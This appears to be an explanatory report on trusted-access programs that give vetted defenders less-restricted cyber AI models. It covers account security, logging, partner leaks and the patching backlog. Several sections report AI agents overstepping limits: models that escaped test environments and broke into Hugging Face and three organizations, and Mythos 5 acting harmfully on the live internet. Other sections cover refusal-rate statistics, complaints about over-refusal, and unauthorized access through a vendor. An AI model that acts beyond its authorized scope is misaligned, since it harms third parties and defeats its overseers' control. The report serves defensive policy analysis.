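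Opus 5.5 was a sensible choice for the October test, since it had outscored Mythos 5.1 on the same benchmark, 67.6% to 61.7%. The newer Mythos 5.2, which all three tiers now include, scores 76.3%, so an impostor in the Red Team tier can probably do more today than the October result suggests. Anthropic lists OpenAI's GPT‑6 Cyber at 61%, but notes that the two companies' scores come from different tasks, so they can't be used to judge whose model is better at attacking.

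### Models trained for security work

OpenAI's two Daybreak tiers work differently from Anthropic's. Daybreak Blue gives users OpenAI's general-purpose models for work such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and checking patches. When OpenAI introduced the tier in August, it removed the outer filters from GPT‑5.6 Sol for Blue users. The model still refuses many requests because of its training. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives penetration testing of live systems as an example. Daybreak Red gives users separate models that OpenAI has trained to accept such work.

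OpenAI had offered models of this kind before it created the two tiers.

| Model | Released | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.4‑Cyber | April 2026 | Fewer refusals, and analysis of compiled programs without their source code |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber | Full version on June 22, 2026 | More permissive behavior for specialized work such as authorized red teaming |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | August 10, 2026 | Training to find zero-days and build exploit chains, and still fewer refusals |
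| GPT‑6 Cyber | November 5, 2026 | Better exploit writing, and training to stay within the limits a user sets |

BlockPort's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that GPT‑5.4‑Cyber could analyze compiled software, so it could help with products whose makers don't share their source code. Software usually reaches customers compiled into instructions for a processor, and defenders rarely have the source code for a purchased program or piece of malware they want to check.

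With GPT‑5.5, OpenAI offered three levels of access. Ordinary users got the standard safeguards, while verified defenders got the same model with safeguards better suited to their work. A smaller group, subject to stronger identity checks and account controls, could try GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) describes the full version that followed in June, intended for verified defenders doing authorized work.

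In OpenAI's measurements, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber complied with 95.0% of a set of hazardous requests, up from 57.3% for GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. The increase matters in practice because a red team that had to rephrase two of every five requests would lose a lot of time.

GPT‑6 Cyber is also more skilled than its predecessor, scoring 48.5% on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT‑5.6‑Cyber scored 32.1%. Much of its advantage over GPT‑6 Astra, the general-purpose model, comes from its willingness to do tasks that Astra refuses. In a test of breaking into websites, GPT‑6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws present and Astra found 32%. On RemoteExploitBench, GPT‑6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them, ETV Bharat reports. OpenAI attributes the missing 5% to a single task, so the test probably had only about 20 tasks.

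A model that refuses less can also do more damage by mistake. During the summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT‑6 Cyber partly on a simulation of that incident to teach it which systems it may touch. In OpenAI's own tests without special instructions, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber avoided attacking services outside the permitted scope 94.49% of the time. That is about one violation in every 18 tests, a rate that would alarm a company testing its live systems. GPT‑6 Cyber reached 99.93%, or about one violation in 1,400 tests, and 100% with the instructions OpenAI uses in deployment.

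These results provide little evidence about the risk from impostors, because a model that stays within the scope its user sets will also do so for a criminal who lists someone else's network as permitted. OpenAI therefore added identity and account security requirements and more monitoring for GPT‑6 Cyber. The model also has to check in with OpenAI more often when a user asks for something high-risk.

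Specialized models take extra time to train, and they reach fewer people. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a page for developers, describes a single model name that always points to one of the company's advanced cyber models, so an approved team can move to a newer one without rewriting its software. The page lists GPT‑5.6‑Cyber as the default. GPT‑6 Cyber went to a limited number of Red customers first, and OpenAI says it is expanding access over time, so a defender with Red access may still have to wait for the best model.

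### The complaint about Daybreak Blue

Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a November report in The Vanguard USA that cited TechCrunch. OpenAI's own figures support part of the complaint. Blue hardly changed how GPT‑5.6 Sol responded to the most hazardous requests, and the newer GPT‑6.2 Astra, which keeps its standard safeguards under Blue, refused every task on RemoteExploitBench. The limits affect individuals most because they can't apply for Red.

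OpenAI's general reason for the two tiers is that some work is riskier. It built Blue for a broad range of defensive tasks and reserves Red for what it calls "more specialized, closely governed work", including penetration testing. Thousands of people use Daybreak, and an individual can join Blue by passing an identity check and meeting a few account requirements. If Blue included everything in Red, an impostor would only have to get past that check to use a model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cyber capability.

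Blue does help with less hazardous work. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that it closed the gap that had kept Hugging Face's staff from using the leading models while responding to the break-in. Investigators have to show a model malicious code and records of an attack, which an outer filter can easily misclassify as preparation for an attack. Removing that filter can help them a great deal even if the model still refuses to write an exploit chain.

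The researchers' argument is strongest for tasks that open-weight models can already do. An attacker can download such a model, so when Blue refuses the same task, it mostly inconveniences honest users, who then have to run the open-weight model themselves. For tasks only the newest models can do, refusing does keep the capability from attackers. OpenAI could therefore test the best open-weight models regularly and have Blue allow at least the tasks they can do. Anthropic already applies a similar rule in Fable 5, where it aims to block vulnerability finding only when other widely available models would miss the flaws.

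Such a rule would still leave independent researchers without the newest abilities. OpenAI could give proven researchers a limited form of Red, such as one that writes demonstration exploits only against software in an isolated test environment that OpenAI controls. Researchers could then prove that a flaw is real without being able to use the model against a live network. The exploit could still leak, so this access would suit people with a record of reporting flaws privately better than Blue users in general.

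### Handing over the weights

None of the 2026 programs is known to have given partners the model weights. Partners use the models through the developer's own service or through cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft. Even where an organization can keep its own records, as Anthropic plans for some customers, the model stays on the developer's or cloud company's servers.

Hosted access has serious limitations for some defenders. A power company may have deliberately cut its control systems off from the internet, and a government agency may be unable to send secret code to an outside company. Hosted access can also end suddenly. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. A partner with its own copy of the weights could have kept working.

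But a developer that handed over a model's weights would lose nearly all control over its use. It couldn't see what the partner asked the model to do, close a dishonest employee's account, or fix a weakness in the safeguards. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. One stolen copy would give attackers an equivalent model and end the defenders' head start, so each additional partner would put all the others at risk. The partner would also need the hardware to run a very large model and staff who knew how to keep the model secure, and few organizations outside governments and the largest technology companies have both.

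A developer could reduce the danger by installing the model on locked equipment at the partner's site and keeping control of the keys. The partner's data would then stay on its premises, but a skilled thief with physical access might still extract the weights. The developer could instead hand over a smaller model that does one job, such as checking the settings of industrial equipment, and has little ability to write exploits. A defender with an isolated network can also download a general open-weight model today, if it can accept one that is several months behind the best hosted models.

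## Preventing leaks and misuse by partners

When a developer approves a partner, it also trusts everyone who can get into the partner's accounts. An honest hospital chain can have a login stolen, employ someone who sells what the model finds, or run an AI agent that accidentally enters another company's network. The developer can switch off a hosted model, but only after somebody notices the problem.

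| How harm arises | Main controls | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the partner's login | Phishing-resistant login, short-lived credentials, approved network addresses | Requests from a new place, or unlike the team's usual work |
| An employee or contractor acts alone | Background checks, few users, separate permissions for each team | Work on targets that nobody at the partner authorized |
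| The partner lets customers use the model | Contract terms, separate approval for outside work | More users or more varied targets than the application described |
| Someone leaks findings | Nondisclosure agreements, less detailed reports, hidden markers | Public code that matches a private report, or attacks soon after partners get notice |
| An AI agent goes beyond its permitted targets | Blocked outbound connections, human approval of risky steps | Connections to systems outside the agreed list |

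Most of these signs can have innocent explanations. A red team that tests its company's Singapore office at three in the morning looks much like a thief. The developer has to know what the team normally does to tell the two apart, and many customers don't want the developer to know that much.

### Securing the accounts

In its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic sets stricter security conditions for the tiers with fewer safeguards.

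| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Two proofs of identity; phishing-resistant from December 15, 2026 | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on |
| API keys | Replaced at least every seven days; no long-lived keys from December 15 | Replaced at least every seven days | Replaced at least every seven days |
| Accounts and devices | None listed | Company-domain accounts, devices the organization controls | The same, with managed devices and malware protection |
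| Network | None listed | Controls on outbound connections | Controls on outbound connections |
| People | No default limit | Up to 75, with background checks | Up to 25, with background checks |

A thief can get past an ordinary second login step, such as a code sent by text message, by setting up a fake login page and passing the code on to the real site within seconds. A phishing-resistant method, such as a physical security key, responds only to the real site, so the fake page collects nothing useful.

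An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use the model without a person logging in. Anyone who copies the key can use it until it expires. Seven days is a long time for a stolen key to work, because at the speed GPT‑6.2 Astra reached in AISI's December test, a thief with a new key to a similar model could break into about ten well-protected networks before it expires. The filters on Defense Access should stop most complete attacks, so a seven-day key is more tolerable there.

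Anthropic recommends replacing API keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which the partner's own computer system confirms a program's identity so the program can receive a temporary credential. In Anthropic's developer console, the two upper tiers already work only when API keys are switched off, though their application rules still mention seven-day key replacement. The same restriction will apply to Defense Access from December 15.

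The limits of 75 or 25 users include administrators, who can add only members of the team named in the application. A manager can plausibly know 25 people and what each is working on, but will need logs to keep track of 75. Background checks help less against employees who act alone, because the checks cover a person's past and the partner carries them out itself.

OpenAI gave individual Daybreak users until October 1, 2026 to register a physical security key and turn on a setting that disables sign-in by password, email code or text code. It warns that users who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may never get back into their accounts. That is a serious risk for a volunteer maintainer, but a stolen account with reduced safeguards would be worse.

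Further rules for GPT‑6 Cyber require an organization to register the network addresses from which it will use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, so a key copied to a computer elsewhere won't work. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* also lists continuous monitoring for misalignment, meaning signs that the model is breaking its rules, and targeted oversight of work involving critical infrastructure. The reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects. None of this stops a dishonest employee who uses an approved account from a registered address. Someone has to examine the account's activity to catch that employee.

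### Keeping records to detect misuse

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, including the public Fable models, for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. An extortion campaign may consist of requests that look harmless one at a time.

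Misuse can also spread across several sessions and accounts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The company says it has seen people use credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior. A filter that checks each request without keeping a record cannot compare it with earlier ones.

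By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless they are under a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep them.

Many banks, hospitals and law firms object even to this. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that such firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy rules, including the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That overstates the GDPR, which allows companies to store data under certain conditions. But a firm that lets another company hold its data may have to notify every customer and rewrite contracts. Security teams have another reason to worry,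 because their conversations may contain unpatched flaws and working exploits, and a thief who stole Anthropic's records could get many partners' findings at once.

Anthropic requires everyone in its Cyber Verification Program to accept data retention, except organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models. Those organizations can use the program internally without retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary arrangement that lets eligible customers use Fable models without retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse.

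The intended replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from the fall of 2026. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the records for signs of serious misuse and send alerts directly to the customer, without review by Anthropic's staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then needs its own staff to handle the alerts. A water utility with two IT staff can't do this around the clock the way a large bank can.

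This design works well against stolen logins, because the customer is the victim and wants to know about the theft. It is much weaker if the customer is the culprit or if a dishonest employee is on the team that reads the alerts. Anthropic should at least learn when a serious alert occurs in its upper tiers and how the partner resolved it.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the prompts or answers. Organizations must set it up before using GPT‑6 Cyber with zero data retention. OpenAI can follow up on a signal, but without the conversation it will depend on the partner to explain what happened.

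Both companies have more trouble preventing misuse when partners reach their models through another company's platform. OpenAI said in April that it might limit zero data retention for its more permissive models, especially on platforms where it knows less about the user and the purpose of a request, as Help Net Security reported. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service didn't yet support human review of safety alerts in October, so Anthropic offered the program there only to organizations exempt from data retention, whose conversations it didn't keep.

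Partners also have to believe that the developer will use the records only to prevent misuse. In late October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue users with personal accounts that it would use their sessions "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing data. Some feared that OpenAI would train models on their work and compete with their businesses. Fouad Matin, by then OpenAI's safety lead, told CyberScoop's Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data to prevent abuse. A developer that wants defenders to accept monitoring should state in the contract, from the start, that it will use the records only for that purpose.

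### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft has shared secret details of flaws with outside companies since 2008, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft tells approved security vendors about vulnerabilities before it publishes its monthly patches. SC Magazine explains that this lets vendors prepare their products to protect customers as soon as the patches come out.

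In March 2012, code for attacking a critical Windows flaw appeared on a Chinese-language forum. The details matched what Microsoft had told its MAPP partners. Softpedia reports that Microsoft had patched the flaw only a few days earlier, so many users were still exposed. eWeek reports that the leak came before the patch, which conflicts with Softpedia's dates.

The researcher who discovered the flaw had reported it through the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys vulnerabilities and passes them to software makers. The researcher and the initiative denied leaking it. SecurityWeek reported that the code contained markers used by Microsoft's security response team, which suggested that it came from material Microsoft had handled.

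In May, Microsoft named Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese firewall maker, as the source of the leak. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) states that the firm had broken its nondisclosure agreement and been removed from the program. Microsoft also strengthened its controls. It wouldn't say how it had traced the leak to DPTech or exactly what the firm had done, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*. The markers are good evidence that the code came from Microsoft's material, but the public has only Microsoft's word that DPTech was responsible.

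The evidence about the 2025 attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, is weaker. A researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May. The trade publication teiss, relaying Reuters, reports that Microsoft notified MAPP members on June 24, July 3 and July 7, and first saw attempts to exploit the flaws on July 7. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reported that several experts suspected a member had misused the information, and that Microsoft investigated. China denied any involvement in the hacking.

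The suspicion is based on timing. A dishonest member would have had 13 days between the first notice and the first known attempts, enough time to prepare an attack. But someone connected with the contest could also have leaked the flaw, or the attackers could have found it themselves. There is no published evidence comparable to the markers in 2012.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft nevertheless limited access for members in countries, including China, that require them to report vulnerabilities to their governments. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that these members now get a general written description instead of demonstration exploit code.

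The change makes sense even if nobody leaked anything, because a company can't keep information secret if its government can demand it. The change probably also slows down the vendors who protect Chinese hospitals and businesses that run Microsoft's software. AI developers face the same problem when they admit partners from many countries. Identity checks can't solve it, since a partner may be who it claims to be and still have to hand over information by law.

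MAPP's members receive details of particular flaws, so a leak exposes only those flaws. But someone using a partner's account on an AI model can keep finding new flaws until the developer closes the account.

### The reported use of Mythos Preview

A small group from a private online forum reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Two weeks later, on April 21, Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model regularly, and said it had seen screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group still had access when Bloomberg's article appeared.

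Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. It had found no sign of a breach beyond that environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The demonstration is fairly strong evidence that the group could use the model. The claim that the group used it for things other than hacking comes from Bloomberg's unnamed source, and outsiders can't check it.

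As far as is publicly known, the misuse came to light because someone told a journalist. Anthropic may already have noticed something, but it evidently hadn't responded effectively, because the group was still using the model after two weeks. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the result of its investigation or said what it changed. It introduced 30-day retention in June and tightened its account rules later, but there is no public evidence that either was a response to this case.

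The contractor's environment didn't belong to a Glasswing partner. Anthropic uses a few outside vendors to help develop its models, and their staff can have access before any partner does. If the group had wanted to attack someone, defenders would have had no head start, even on the first day. A developer should therefore hold its suppliers to rules at least as strict as those for its partners.

### Agents that exceed their scope

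A partner's AI agents can break into systems without the partner intending it. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises run by Irregular, the company behind CyScenarioBench. The exercise machines should have been cut off from the internet, but a configuration mistake left them connected. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic found this happened in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed.

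Anthropic started the review after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring or a closer reading of the logs could have revealed the problem sooner. Irregular is a security specialist, so less experienced partners are likely to make similar mistakes.

In a separate incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet while AISI was testing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and that the cyber safeguards were off in both cases. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, and also the model's motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

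Blocking outbound connections would have prevented the break-ins during Irregular's exercises. A red team that needs the internet to reach its targets cannot block all of them, but it can give the agent a list of permitted addresses and have the network refuse everything else.

Better training helps, but a busy partner can't rely on it alone. A partner running 10,000 automated tests would still have about seven violations a month if it ran that many each month, at the rate ETV Bharat reported for GPT‑6 Cyber without special instructions. Good instructions can lower that number, but a single overlooked setting defeated the precautions at Irregular.

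### Ending a partner's access

Some suspensions are automatic. If an organization exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the program's permissions until it removes a user. OpenAI withdraws an individual's approval if their account no longer has a qualifying security key, but lets them correct the problem.

The developer decides how to respond to suspected abuse. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" when it sees activity that violates its policies. VPN Central's *OpenAI releases five-point plan to strengthen AI-powered cyber defense* describes milder steps that OpenAI can take first, such as blocking more requests, lowering a user's quota, asking for a new login or moving the account to a lower tier. These steps suit ambiguous signs because a legitimate red team can log in again and keep working, while someone using a stolen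 account may not be able to.

A partner can revoke its own employees' access, and should be able to do so within minutes when someone resigns or loses a laptop. Governments can also end access. The US order in June cut off Mythos 5 even for partners that nobody had accused of wrongdoing.

Closing a partner's account stops further use of the model, but the partner keeps what it has already obtained, including lists of unpatched flaws, working exploits and whatever its staff have learned. It may also have used the model's answers to train another model, a practice called distillation. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI is seeing more distillation attempts.

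After removing a partner for misuse, the developer should therefore find out which unpatched flaws the partner knew about and warn the software's makers, so they can speed up the fixes or publish a temporary workaround. The developer needs records to do this. Microsoft took about seven weeks to name DPTech after acknowledging the leaked code, while Anthropic normally deletes conversations after 30 days. Anthropic keeps them longer if they are under investigation, but if a leak surfaces in the sixth week, they may already have been deleted.

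For the upper tiers, a developer could delete the conversations on schedule but keep a short list of the flaws each partner has found until the patches are out. If the records are in the partner's own cloud account, the partner will have the most reason to destroy them when the developer needs them. The contract should therefore require the partner to preserve them and hand them to an independent investigator.

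## Turning findings into fixes and judging the result

Billions of devices encrypt their connections with wolfSSL, a library of ready-made code that programs build in. In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found a critical flaw in it that would have let attackers forge security certificates, which devices use to tell whether a website is genuine. People visiting a fake bank or email site could not have noticed, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. The library now has a patch. But finding a flaw is the first of several steps toward a safe device, and people still do much of the work in the later ones.

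### From discovery to installation

The model first produces a candidate, or a suspected flaw that nobody has checked. Someone has to reproduce it and show that an attacker could reach the faulty code. For wolfSSL, a convincing test would be to forge a certificate that the library accepts as genuine. When Anthropic scans open-source software, it relies mostly on outside security firms for this work.

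Confirmed flaws then need ranking, because maintainers can't fix everything at once. Claude rates each flaw when it finds it, but severity depends on how people run the software, which the source code often doesn't show. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the example of Temporal Server, which runs automated workflows. Claude rated a flaw in it critical because an attacker could interfere with other users' workflows. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential.

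The model often overrated severity. Among the first 27 of Anthropic's findings to receive numbers in the CVE list of known vulnerabilities, the model had rated eight as critical, and only one kept that rating. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) covers a larger sample. Among flaws with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer who worked through reports in order of the model's ratings would often start with less serious ones.

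Next, the maintainers get a private report. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its findings, where each entry starts as a date and a hash, which commits the company to the details without revealing them (Anthropic, 2026). The status and severity appear once the report has gone out. The project's name stays secret until the disclosure window closes.

After the maintainers publish a patch, it still has to reach users. A company that builds wolfSSL into its routers has to add the new version to its own software, test it and send out an update, which the routers' owners then have to install. In its public counts, Anthropic records a flaw as "patched upstream" once the original project has a fix, even if every router in use still runs the old code.

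### Where the queue forms

Finding flaws used to take so much expert time that checking them was a smaller problem. Help Net Security reported figures, up to May 22, for Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, in which a model did the searching.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 |
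| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 |
| Fixed | 97 |

Findings pile up before outside review and again before maintainers fix them. More than 21,000 were still waiting for someone outside Anthropic to look at them, and maintainers had acknowledged about 1,450 reports but fixed only 97 flaws. Schneier thought it weird that so few of the flaws found through Glasswing had patches. For the open-source flaws, this is probably because most hadn't reached a maintainer and many of the reports that had reached one were only weeks old.

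The firms confirmed 90.8% of the candidates they reviewed. Echo, the software security company that compiled these figures, points out that the firms probably didn't review a random sample, so the confirmation rate may be lower for the remaining candidates.

By early October, reviewers had checked about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). That is about 30 a day since May. On November 2, Anthropic counted 37,966 candidates. At 30 a day, reviewers would need almost three years to check the rest, even if the model found nothing new.

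Anthropic's OSS Scanner avoids the shortage of reviewers by sending results straight to projects that sign up. Garrity, who tracks vulnerabilities for VulnCheck, objects in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that this shifts the checking to maintainers. Curl's experience supports his objection. If each of the first 45 vulnerabilities reported to curl had taken two hours to assess, a volunteer would have spent more than two full working weeks on them and learned of five minor flaws.

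Fixing the problem is harder than assessing the report. The maintainer has to write a fix that doesn't break anything for existing users, test it on each version the project supports, publish a release and tell users how urgent the update is. Someone who maintains a project in the evenings may have to choose between this work and everything else the project needs.

Large projects have more people but also far more reports. Each release of the Linux kernel used to fix about 500 flaws with CVE numbers, and TechSpot (2026) reports that the number has risen to nearly 2,000. Trusted access programs account for only some of this increase. GLM‑5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in the kernel and other major open-source projects. Several teams can therefore report the same flaw, and the maintainers have to read each report to identify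 duplicates.

### What Glasswing's partners found

A company that scans its own code doesn't have to wait for a volunteer. By early June, Glasswing's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* adds that most partners had found hundreds each.

Anthropic published a much larger total in October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own open-source scans found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 had a high or critical rating.

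The partners' total comes from only 33 organizations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. That is an average of about 3,900 flaws each, far more than the two best-known early results. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had reported about 2,000 bugs by May, and Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. A few organizations with very large codebases may account for much of the total.

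The organizations also checked and counted the flaws themselves, so "verified" may not mean the same thing in all 33 reports. Cloudflare's early result counts bugs, for example, while Mozilla's counts vulnerabilities. Of the 45 vulnerabilities the scanner reported in curl, curl's team accepted 41 as genuine bugs but only five as vulnerabilities. A company that counts every genuine bug could therefore report about eight times as many flaws as one that applies curl's standard to the same code.

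Anthropic says the true impact is probably at least five times higher, because so few partners answered the survey. There were about 200 partners in June, so this roughly assumes that the others found almost as much, on average, as the 33 that answered. But about 150 of the 200 had joined only that month, and organizations with impressive results had more reason to answer. The multiplier is therefore a guess, and 129,000 is the better figure to use.

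Far fewer flaws have been repaired. Punto Informatico reports more than 9,300 patches for the partners' and Anthropic's findings combined, or about one for every 14 flaws. One patch can fix several flaws, and some partners may not have reported their patches. Still, if each patch fixed one flaw and the partners patched only severe ones, more than 70% of the severe flaws would remain open.

### How many open-source flaws have fixes?

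The fix rate for Anthropic's own scans depends on which of the company's counts one uses. In September, its ledger listed about 2,300 findings that maintainers had received, and 202 of them, or about 9%, had fixes. By November 2, the number of fixes had risen by only 15, to 217. VulnCheck compares those 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates and calls it a "staggering failure". That comparison is too harsh, because most of those candidates never reached a maintainer who could have fixed them.

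The ledger also seems to miss some repairs. Garrity noticed in September that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, while the ledger showed fewer than half as many. By November, he had used outside records, such as changes to the Linux kernel, to trace 442 CVE entries to Anthropic. A CVE entry doesn't prove that a fix exists, but projects often publish the two together. The real number of fixes is therefore probably in the hundreds, well above 217 but still small next to 5,500 verified flaws.

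Part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misunderstanding of the more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger. Anthropic defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of its own findings, but VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic was withholding them. Anthropic did report many of the duplicates to maintainers before noticing them, which wasted work. It lowered three of its published totals because of the duplicates.

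Anthropic counts duplicates as real findings, along with flaws that maintainers confirm but decline to fix. The share it counts as real could therefore rise to 94.2% while duplicates multiplied, and a maintainer could get a batch of reports that are 94% "true" and still find little in it worth repairing.

### Results from government agencies

In November, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which helps protect EU institutions, reported on a review that used several companies' models to examine 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% as genuine, according to OpenAI, whose models were among those tested.

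Maintainers know their own software and have no stake in a model's reputation, so their confirmation is stronger evidence than a model developer's own count. But OpenAI doesn't say how many issues the models raised in total or how many of the 84 were serious, and Curl's 91% would also look excellent in a summary without those figures. If maintainers assessed the most convincing reports first, a smaller share of the rest will probably be confirmed.

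ENISA separately used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four have fixes. The most serious was in Vulnerability-Lookup, a program for tracking vulnerabilities. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* explains that the program didn't check whether an account recovery link had already been used, so an attacker with an old link could reset the password and take over the account.

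In September, CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, published six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system on MikroTik's routers. Its researchers directed the models and tested each suspicion on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they prevented the attacks it had observed. Six flaws is far fewer than 129,000, but in this case someone outside the AI company checked both the flaws and the fixes. The number of routers that have the update is unknown.

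British government departments held hackathons in which staff used advanced models to search for flaws. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that they had found more than 400 by June and patched hundreds. The departments patched a much larger share of their flaws than open-source projects have, probably because they could assign people to fix what they found.

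### GPT‑6 Cyber and the Linux kernel

Press accounts differ on what OpenAI's model did with 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Johnson reports that GPT‑6 Cyber developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, that OpenAI reported them all, and that they now have patches. The Vanguard USA, relaying TechCrunch, describes an effort that prepared patches for 948 "potential issues".

Both can be true, since the model could have written an exploit to prove that each flaw was real, and OpenAI could then have prepared a patch for it. ETV Bharat's count of 948 working exploits supports the first of these steps. If each flaw has a working exploit, "potential issues" is too weak a description.

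The claim that every flaw has been patched is less certain. It appears only in Johnson's account, which is based on what OpenAI officials told reporters, and a patch that OpenAI has prepared protects nobody until the kernel's maintainers accept it. The safest reading is that there are 948 exploits and a patch for each, but that the number of machines with the patches installed is unknown.

TechCrunch puts the cost at $1.2 million, which would be about $1,270 per flaw. The only support for that figure here is a secondhand account in The Vanguard USA, which gives no breakdown, so it's unclear whether the total covers failed searches or OpenAI's staff time. It is at least plausible, since Help Net Security puts the cost of finding a flaw worth acting on with Mythos Preview at a few thousand dollars. Neither figure includes the maintainers' time.

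### Measuring whether defenders gained

A program could find 100,000 flaws without making anyone harder to attack. Four measures would be better than a count of flaws for judging whether a head start helped.

| Measure | What is public in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share of confirmed flaws with a fix | Partial and conflicting counts from Anthropic, plus results for small sets of flaws from government agencies |
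| Time from report to fix | An early two-week average for severe flaws, and dates for findings whose details Anthropic has revealed |
| Share of users who have installed the fix | General surveys, but no regular figures from the programs |
| Flaws that attackers found independently | A count of Anthropic's findings under attack, but no systematic comparison |

Averaging the time to fix over patched flaws alone can make repairs look faster than they are. If maintainers fix four of ten flaws in ten days each and the other six are still open after 100 days, the average is ten days. A developer can avoid this by publishing the share of reported flaws that have a fix after 30 days and after 90. Anthropic's ledger could provide these figures, though Garrity warns that the company updates it in occasional batches, so the date a finding appears publicly can be misleading.

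Figures on installation are the hardest to get, because a maintainer of free software usually doesn't know who uses it. *EU cyber scores look healthy, but 45% of surveyed IT providers take months to patch* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an ENISA study in which 45% of the IT service providers surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches. Three months is most of the four-month window at the low end of AISI's range, so many of these providers would miss the head-start condition even if maintainers wrote every patch immediately. Browser makers and cloud companies can see which versions their customers run, and developers could require them to share this data in return for early access.

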